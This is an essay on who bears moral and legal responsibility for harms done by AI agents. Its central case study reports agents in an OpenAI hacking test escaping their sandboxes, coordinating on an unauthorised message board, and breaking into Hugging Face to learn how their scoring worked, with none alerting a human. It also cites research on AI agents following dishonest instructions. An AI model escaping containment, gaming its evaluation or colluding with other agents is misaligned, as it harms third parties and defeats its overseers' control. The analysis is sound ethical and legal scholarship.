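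Sparrow's argument assumes that if an agent acts from its own ends, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. This is false of people. If a gang leader sends a violent man to collect a debt and the man kills the debtor for his own pleasure, both are responsible. Even if the leader is responsible only for sending him, an officer who sends out a weapon that may kill prisoners is at least responsible for sending it, and may deserve severe blame for that. Sparrow also says that grieving relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and what that person's reasons were. The officer can be made to explain why she trusted the machine, though not why it chose those victims.

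### Sharing responsibility, or signing for it

Even when several people are responsible, it may be hard to decide who should answer first. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that users, developers, deployers and third parties all lack complete control over an AI agent, which makes it hard to blame any one person. We don't require complete control of anybody else, but in practice the parties can still blame one another. The bank can say the developer promised a reliable agent, the developer can say the bank should have checked large payments, and the manager can say he followed the bank's policy. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility may become so diffuse that it has little effect.

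Sharing responsibility doesn't have to reduce it in this way. If two accomplices rob a safe, neither becomes half as blameworthy because the other helped. The bank and the developer may each have made a serious mistake, and the customer can fairly demand an explanation from both. How the bank and the developer divide the cost is a separate question.

Some philosophers would also hold the machine responsible. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that future military robots could be morally responsible and blameworthy. It also warns that armies might deploy such robots without making them sensitive to moral considerations. If an army did that, the robot's blameworthiness would do little to excuse the army.

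Others accept that there is a gap and propose ways to fill it. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for a robot in advance. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) mentions a related proposal by Goetze for "vicarious responsibility", or responsibility for what another agent does.

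A general who signs an agreement to take responsibility for whatever a robot does is like someone who guarantees a friend's loan. If the friend doesn't repay it, the guarantor has to, even though she did nothing wrong. The general could be obliged to explain the robot's actions, compensate its victims and resign, which would give him a good reason to inspect the robot before using it. But his signature can't make him *deserve* blame for a harm that he took every reasonable care to prevent. It also matters whether he signs voluntarily, in the sense that he is unconstrained. If an army threatens to dismiss a junior officer unless she signs, the army is mostly protecting her superiors.

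### The breach of Hugging Face

We can test these ideas on a case from July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its AI agents could break into software. It ran the agents in "sandboxes", environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They obtained some private data and, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

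Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI set the scope of their work and could remove non-public information from their report. They relied heavily on AI, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the records. They warn that its summaries may have been too charitable to the agents.

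Each agent had to break into a target program through one particular weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. But many of the tasks were impossible. The test's creators estimated that roughly 30–40% were, and OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out what data to submit, but wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it.

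METR infers that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal answers. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time classified about 60% as mainly interested in the scoring and 30% as mainly interested in solutions or other agents' records. Earlier accounts, such as one in Fortune (2026), said that the agents were looking for answers, and OpenAI still calls this a primary cause. METR admits that the two aims are hard to separate. The agents gained nothing from the attack, because OpenAI's scoring program didn't make the check they feared.

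### What the agents did on purpose

If an AI agent acts intentionally whenever its goals and beliefs best explain what it does, then these agents broke into Hugging Face intentionally, because they did it to find out about the scoring. The expense and alarm they caused were side effects. Fortune reports that a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate said publicly that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

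The agents' written reasoning also shows that many recognised the attack as outside their task. METR quotes one agent that noted this, added that its task was impossible and that its peers were attacking anyway, and decided to continue. A few agents refused to take part. One agent gave up a plan to email a researcher for access to his data after another objected that this would be manipulative. A search of the records found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

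An agent with an impossible task does not seem to have been under constraint, because it could have stopped and reported that it had failed. We have no reason to think that failing a test would have been bad for it, and the other agents had little power to threaten it. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it recognised that it had no permission to attack Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead when another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. If a person gave that message and deadline as an excuse, we would think it feeble.

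The agents resemble an addict who recognises a reason but seldom acts on it. But their behaviour is mainly evidence of how OpenAI had trained them and the conditions it had put them in. When OpenAI later gave its agents the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, their tendency to break into infrastructure during this test could fall more than a hundredfold.

### What OpenAI intended and what it could have foreseen

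OpenAI deliberately trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, told it to attack software, and turned off safeguards to measure its full abilities. Neither report contains any evidence that anybody at OpenAI intended to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI emphasises that no human directed the agents' actions. This is a good answer to the charge that OpenAI hacked Hugging Face intentionally, but not to the charge that it was careless.

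The technical report lists several warnings that OpenAI had. In May, agents began leaving one another messages and found a way onto the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to the same hacking test and found the message board, but those on call advised that the test need not stop. In early July, agents overloaded an internal service, and OpenAI discovered that they had taken control of it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents started a new message board the next day and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July.

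In OpenAI's defence, the agents used software weaknesses that nobody had known about. OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". Warnings also look clearer after a disaster, and the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how important the message board was.

But OpenAI didn't have to foresee the exact route to be negligent. By 7 July, its staff knew that agents in this test had already escaped some of their restrictions, and it wasn't running its usual monitoring of agents' reasoning on the test. OpenAI says the current version of this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The fact that different employees held different parts of the information doesn't help OpenAI's case much. If one bank clerk knows a lock is broken and another leaves money behind it, the bank still should have had a way for the first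 to warn the second. On the published evidence, OpenAI seems to have been negligent, though a court might hear more about what its staff knew and what other developers were doing at the time.

This makes the case a poor example of a responsibility gap. Some people could have stopped the test and had reasons to, although Matthias would be right that nobody could predict the agents' particular actions.

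OpenAI accepted part of this. In its public account, the company says that the incident "should never have occurred" and that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". In the technical report released on the same day, it says only that the signals "could have" done so. By saying "should", OpenAI admits that it failed to do what it ought to have done, and not only that it had an opportunity to act earlier. It doesn't expressly admit legal liability in either document. OpenAI also promised to monitor such tests, isolate them better and make it clearer who can stop them. A company can take responsibility for the future in these ways whether or not it admits past fault.

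### Does competition excuse a developer?

AI companies compete for customers, investors and staff, and a company that stops its tests may fall behind. If this pressure were an unreasonable incentive, it would reduce the blame.

We can compare OpenAI's position with those of Ruth, whose daughter would die if Ruth refused to falsify a bank record, and Joan, who would miss out on £5 million. If OpenAI had stopped the hacking test in June, it would have lost time and perhaps money, so its position was much closer to Joan's. Its later conduct also shows that it could bear such losses. By late August, it had paused some training and was holding back its largest planned training run, which it says caused significant costs and delays. A company may find such costs easier to justify to its investors after a public scandal, which explains why OpenAI didn't stop sooner but doesn't excuse it.

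A developer might argue that if it slows down, a less careful rival will build a more dangerous system. This is an attempted justification, since it appeals to the harm the rival would do. The developer would have to show that the danger is real and that taking the risk reduces it. Even then, the argument could justify continuing the research without justifying a failure to monitor it.

Sparrow describes a similar pressure on armies. The speed that makes autonomous weapons attractive also makes human approval seem like a handicap, so he expects armies to drop it eventually. Each army may feel that it has no choice while its enemies do the same. That would be a good reason for rules that bind every army, but it would hardly excuse any of them for the deaths of surrendering soldiers.

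The pressure on an individual employee can be greater than the pressure on the company. We should blame an engineer less for staying silent if she expects to lose her job for stopping a test. The published accounts don't suggest that this happened at OpenAI. If it did, the company would deserve more blame, because it would have created the pressure.

### Handing over the dishonest part

People who use AI agents have incentives too. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so participants could earn more by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Among those who delegated the reporting to a machine, about 75% were honest when they had to give it explicit rules, but no more than 16% were when they only had to choose a goal somewhere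 between accuracy and profit.

The money on offer was the same, so a larger incentive can't explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that people can ask for "profit" without telling a lie or even saying that they want one. That shouldn't reduce their blame by much. In this game, the false report is how the extra money comes in, not a mere side effect of seeking profit. Someone who chooses the goal with this in mind intends the lie as a means, even if he leaves the wording to the machine. Someone who avoids thinking about how the machine will make the money is more like Anscombe's speeding driver, who ought to have thought about the danger.

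The researchers also found that AI agents obeyed openly dishonest instructions far more often than human agents did. A manager who wants to cheat pensioners usually needs clerks to help him, and some of them may refuse. A payment agent that doesn't refuse removes this check on his conduct, but it doesn't excuse him. But the stakes in a die game are low, and the experiment measured how people behave, not how much others blame them.

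*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) cites earlier findings that people attribute some responsibility to AI systems, though less than to humans. *The Accountability Horizon* cites more recent work by Noh in which ordinary people divide responsibility among the humans and machines involved. Although these findings don't show that machines deserve a share of responsibility, they do suggest that a company could benefit from describing its product as an independent agent, if customers then blame the product for some of what the company did.

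### Liability without a will

A court can hold someone liable for what an AI agent does without deciding whether the agent has a will. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes that an AI can't be legally responsible because it lacks legal personhood, intent or capacity. It adds that the developer can't be responsible either, because the developer can't predict what the agent will do. The second claim is too strong, because a developer or user can be held liable in several ways without proof that they predicted the particular act.

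The most familiar basis for liability is negligence. A person who sues for negligence must usually show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused her loss. The bank's customer would ask whether a careful bank would have let software send £20,000 without a second check, and would not have to prove that the software intended anything.

Employers are often liable for wrongs that their employees commit at work, even if the employers did nothing wrong themselves. But this rule normally requires the employee to have committed a wrong, and software can't commit one in law, so the rule would not normally make the bank liable for what its payment agent does. The customer can argue more simply that the bank chose to make payments through the software, so the payments are the bank's own acts, just as they would be if it had used a cash machine.

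A California law, AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly at fault. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI under Californian law, OpenAI couldn't defend itself just by saying that no human had directed the agents, but it could argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

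Product liability goes further, because the victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed her, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. In deciding whether a product was defective, a court must consider its ability to keep learning after its sale. The manufacturer of Matthias's pet robot therefore couldn't avoid liability to the injured child simply by pointing out that the robot had taught itself to gallop.

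Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for injury, damage to property and the loss of data that they don't use for work. A customer who had lost only money wouldn't be covered. Hugging Face couldn't claim either, because it is a company and because the research model behind most of the attack was never on the market. Unless a member state decides otherwise, manufacturers can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

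These rules decide who pays, and they often don't require a will free from constraint or even an intention. Serious crimes, however, usually require a guilty state of mind. If a careful developer's agent does something that would be fraud if a human did it, and nobody intended or recklessly risked it, there may be no one a court can justly convict. The victim may find this hard to accept, but the alternative is to punish someone who doesn't deserve it. She can still be compensated. Matthias observes that societies already use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents for which nobody is to blame.
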